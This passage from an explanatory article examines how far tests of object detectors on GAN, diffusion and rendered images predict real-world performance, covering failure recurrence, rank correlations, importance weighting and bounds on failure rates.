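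An overall agreement rate can't replace these two figures. The test of car cabins found 89% agreement between the rendered and real versions on whether the system was right. With 12 features in each of 53 scenes, the other 11% would be about 70 disagreements. If the system made 53 mistakes on the rendered scenes, all of them could be among those disagreements, which would mean that no failure recurred. The disagreements could also all be new mistakes on the real scenes, in which case every failure recurred. The paper concludes that failures found in simulation largely transfer to physical settings, but 89% agreement is compatible with either extreme. The researchers recorded whether each version was right for every feature, so they could calculate the recurrence rate without new photographs.

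Testers should also repeat a test on retrained copies of the same detector. Random choices during training affect which borderline scenes a network gets wrong, so a failure that appears in only one copy may disappear with the next update. A failure that recurs in several copies is more likely to come from the training data or the design.

### Do scores on generated images track real ones?

Testers also compare whole sets of images. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) requires at minimum that a synthetic benchmark rank models in the same order as real images do, even if the scores differ. The results for object detectors are mixed so far. Boreiko and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 for five detectors on occluded cars, but Mütze and colleagues' painted objects reversed the order of two detectors' miss rates.

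In the 2021 workshop paper *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, Xu, Souly and Brahma asked whether GAN-generated images could replace real photographs when testing a detector at night. They trained YOLOv5 on daytime photographs taken on Californian highways, then tested it on 149 real night photographs and 149 day photographs that a GAN had turned into night. The table gives the mAP, averaged over five training runs, and the number of objects in each set.

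| Class | mAP, real night | mAP, GAN night | Objects, real night | Objects, GAN night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.189 | 0.392 | 2,055 | 996 |
| Trucks and buses | 0.132 | 0.051 | 227 | 180 |
| Motorbikes | 0.294 | 0.119 | 12 | 21 |
| All classes | 0.205 | 0.188 | 2,294 | 1,197 |

The overall scores are close only because large errors cancel across classes. The GAN images doubled the score for cars and more than halved it for the other two classes. Motorbikes count for a third of the average, although each set has at most 21 of them.

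Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to the objects in the two sets. This is plausible for cars, because the real night photographs had about 14 cars each while the GAN images had about seven, and dense traffic hides more of each car. They conclude that their results do not show whether GAN images alone can validate a detector quantitatively.

Adding 3,511 of the same GAN images to the training set raised mAP on real night photographs from 0.205 to 0.445. The images therefore had much in common with real nights, yet they still gave misleading scores for every class when used for testing, so a generator that improves a detector through training can't be assumed to measure its performance accurately.

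The best evidence that performance on generated images can predict performance on real ones comes from segmentation networks. Loiseau and colleagues used a diffusion model to redraw ordinary street scenes at night, in bad weather or in the style of Indian roads. They then compared 40 networks' scores on these images with their scores on real photographs of the same conditions. The table gives the correlations for several generators.

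| Generator | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GAN trained on real images of the condition | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

Good networks tend to do well on everything, so scores on even a useless set of test images would show some correlation with real results. Loiseau and colleagues therefore also checked how well scores on the original photographs predicted the real results. For night, that correlation was less than half as high as for the generated pictures. Both sets share the same street layouts, so the generated darkness must have supplied the extra information. For Indian roads and fog, the original photographs predicted the networks' ranking about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5's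 pictures did.

The correlation also depends on the generator. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SDXL raised it from 0.71 to 0.93 for Indian roads but slightly lowered it for snow. A tester without real photographs of a condition can't tell whether switching generators would raise or lower the correlation.

Similar studies also need scores on clean images as a baseline. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation networks on artificially degraded images and on real photographs taken in adverse conditions. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. The paper calls the artificial images a reasonable proxy, but how much they add depends on how well scores on clean images would have predicted the results on the real photographs.

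Very high correlations can be misleading too. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports correlations above 0.99 between scores on generated and real images. Each correlation is calculated from one model's scores in four settings, K = 2, 4, 8 and 16. If K is the number of answers to choose from, a model that guessed at random would score 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% on both sets and have a perfect correlation. The absolute differences in score would be more informative.

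### How often does the scene occur?

Suppose a tester samples camera views uniformly and finds one where a detector fails on 90% of images, compared with 5% of all other images. This view fills 2% of the sampled range but only 0.01% of real footage. To isolate the effect of frequency, assume that the failure rates are the same for generated and real images.

| | Sampled scenes | Real footage |
|---|---|---|
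| Failures with the view, per million images | 18,000 | 90 |
| Other failures, per million images | 49,000 | 49,995 |
| The view's share of all failures | 27% | 0.2% |

Eliminating every failure on the view would remove about one in 550 of the detector's failures in use, even though the view looks like its main problem in the generated test. Lowering the failure rate on all other images from 5% to 4% would remove one in five of them.

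Rare failures can still deserve attention, so the tester needs to know how serious a failure is as well as how often it happens. At 30 frames per second, a million frames is about nine hours of video, and the 90 failures with the view take up three seconds. If those seconds come just before collisions, they may matter more than the rest of the video. If each of these failures did a thousand times as much harm as an average one, together they would cause 64% of the total harm.

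### Reweighting, and where it breaks down

Importance weighting converts results from a generated test into an estimate of the failure rate in use. It uses the same kind of weights that the cross-entropy method needs:

P_real(fail) ≈ (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[Q(xᵢ) ≤ ε], with w(x) = p_real(x) / q(x)

Here q is the distribution the tester drew the N scenes from, and p_real is the distribution of scenes in real use. In the example, each scene with the view gets a weight of 0.01% / 2% = 0.005, and each scene without it gets 99.99% / 98% = 1.02. A sample of 10,000 scenes has 180 failures with the view and 490 without it. After weighting, these count as 0.9 and 500 failures, which gives the correct failure rate of 5.01%.

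This requires p_real, which testers rarely know. If the view's share of real footage could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, its share of real failures could be anywhere from 0.02% to 15%. The frequencies of single attributes are not enough, because they don't determine how often attributes occur together. If 10% of footage is shot at night and 5% shows rain, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 5% of footage.

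Weighting also can't restore scenes that the generator never produces. Suppose 20% of real footage is from night and the detector fails on 30% of it. Night then adds six percentage points to the real failure rate, but an estimate from a generator that produces only daylight scenes misses them. One warning sign is that the average weight over all generated scenes, including those the detector handled correctly, would be 0.8 here instead of close to 1. Testers often rescale their weights to average 1, which removes this warning.

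Scenes that the generator produces too rarely cause a different problem. If a kind of scene makes up 10% of real footage but only 0.01% of generated scenes, each generated example gets a weight of 1,000. A sample of 10,000 contains only one such scene on average, and often none. If it contains exactly one, the estimated failure rate is ten percentage points higher when the detector fails on that scene than when it passes. By a standard measure, (Σw)² / Σw², that sample of 10,000 holds only about as much information as 99 real scenes.

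Finally, the formula is valid only if the detector fails as often on a generated scene as on the real scene it represents. Even if we know exactly how common snow is, the result will be wrong if the detector's failure rate on generated snow differs from its rate on real snow.

### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures proves little about a detector's failure rate in real use. If a detector passes 3,000 independent random scenes, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/3,000 = 0.1%, but only for scenes drawn in the same way. For real use, the limit is 0.1% multiplied by the largest weight, plus the share of real scenes that the generator omits. With a largest weight of 1,000, as in the example above, the limit is 100%, so the test doesn't rule out any real failure rate.

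The limit doesn't apply to a search that moves towards low scores, because the scenes are no longer independent random draws. Such a search can also miss failures because it searches poorly. A tester could check this by planting a weakness, such as deleting every detection of a white van from the detector's output, and seeing whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find other weaknesses is not evidence that the detector has none.

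A detector that does well on synthetic images can still miss many objects in real ones. The detector in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), trained only on synthetic images, missed 1.5% of the objects in a held-out synthetic set but 24.5% of those in 53,569 real images. Precision fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, and the paper describes the result as successful transfer. The synthetic test could not have predicted the misses, because its images came from the same source as the training images and left out the same things. A detector trained on real photographs wouldn't have this advantage on a synthetic test, but it could still pass one that omits the cases it handles badly.

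### Hypotheses for real data

If a developer only wants to know which real photographs to take next, the conditions a generated test flags only need to be real weaknesses more often than the conditions it doesn't flag. Suppose the detector is weak in five of 50 conditions, and a generated test flags 12, including four of those five. Two thirds of the flags are wrong, but checking the 12 flagged conditions on real photographs finds four of the five weaknesses with about a quarter of the work of checking all 50.

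The developer can do this without knowing how often any of the conditions occur. In the example of the rare view, finding ten instances in random footage would take about 100,000 frames, but someone who knows which view to look for can park a few cars and take ten photographs. If the true failure rate is 90%, the detector will almost certainly fail on at least five. If it is 5%, the chance of five or more failures is about one in 16,000. The photographs must show different cars in different places, because ten pictures of one car are closer to one test than to ten.

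The developer should also photograph some conditions in which the detector did well on generated images. If it does just as badly on those photographs, the generated test did not help identify the difficult conditions. The most valuable warnings are about failures an engineer would not have guessed, and few studies so far have checked such warnings against real images.

A generator can suggest a useful hypothesis even when its scores are unreliable. In one of Xu and colleagues' GAN-generated night images, YOLOv5 labeled the lower half of a truck as a car, and it made the same mistake in a real night photograph. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the headlights of the car carrying the camera light up only the lower part of tall vehicles. One pair of images can't show how common the error is, but lighting the upper half of a parked truck with a floodlight and running the detector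 again could test the explanation.
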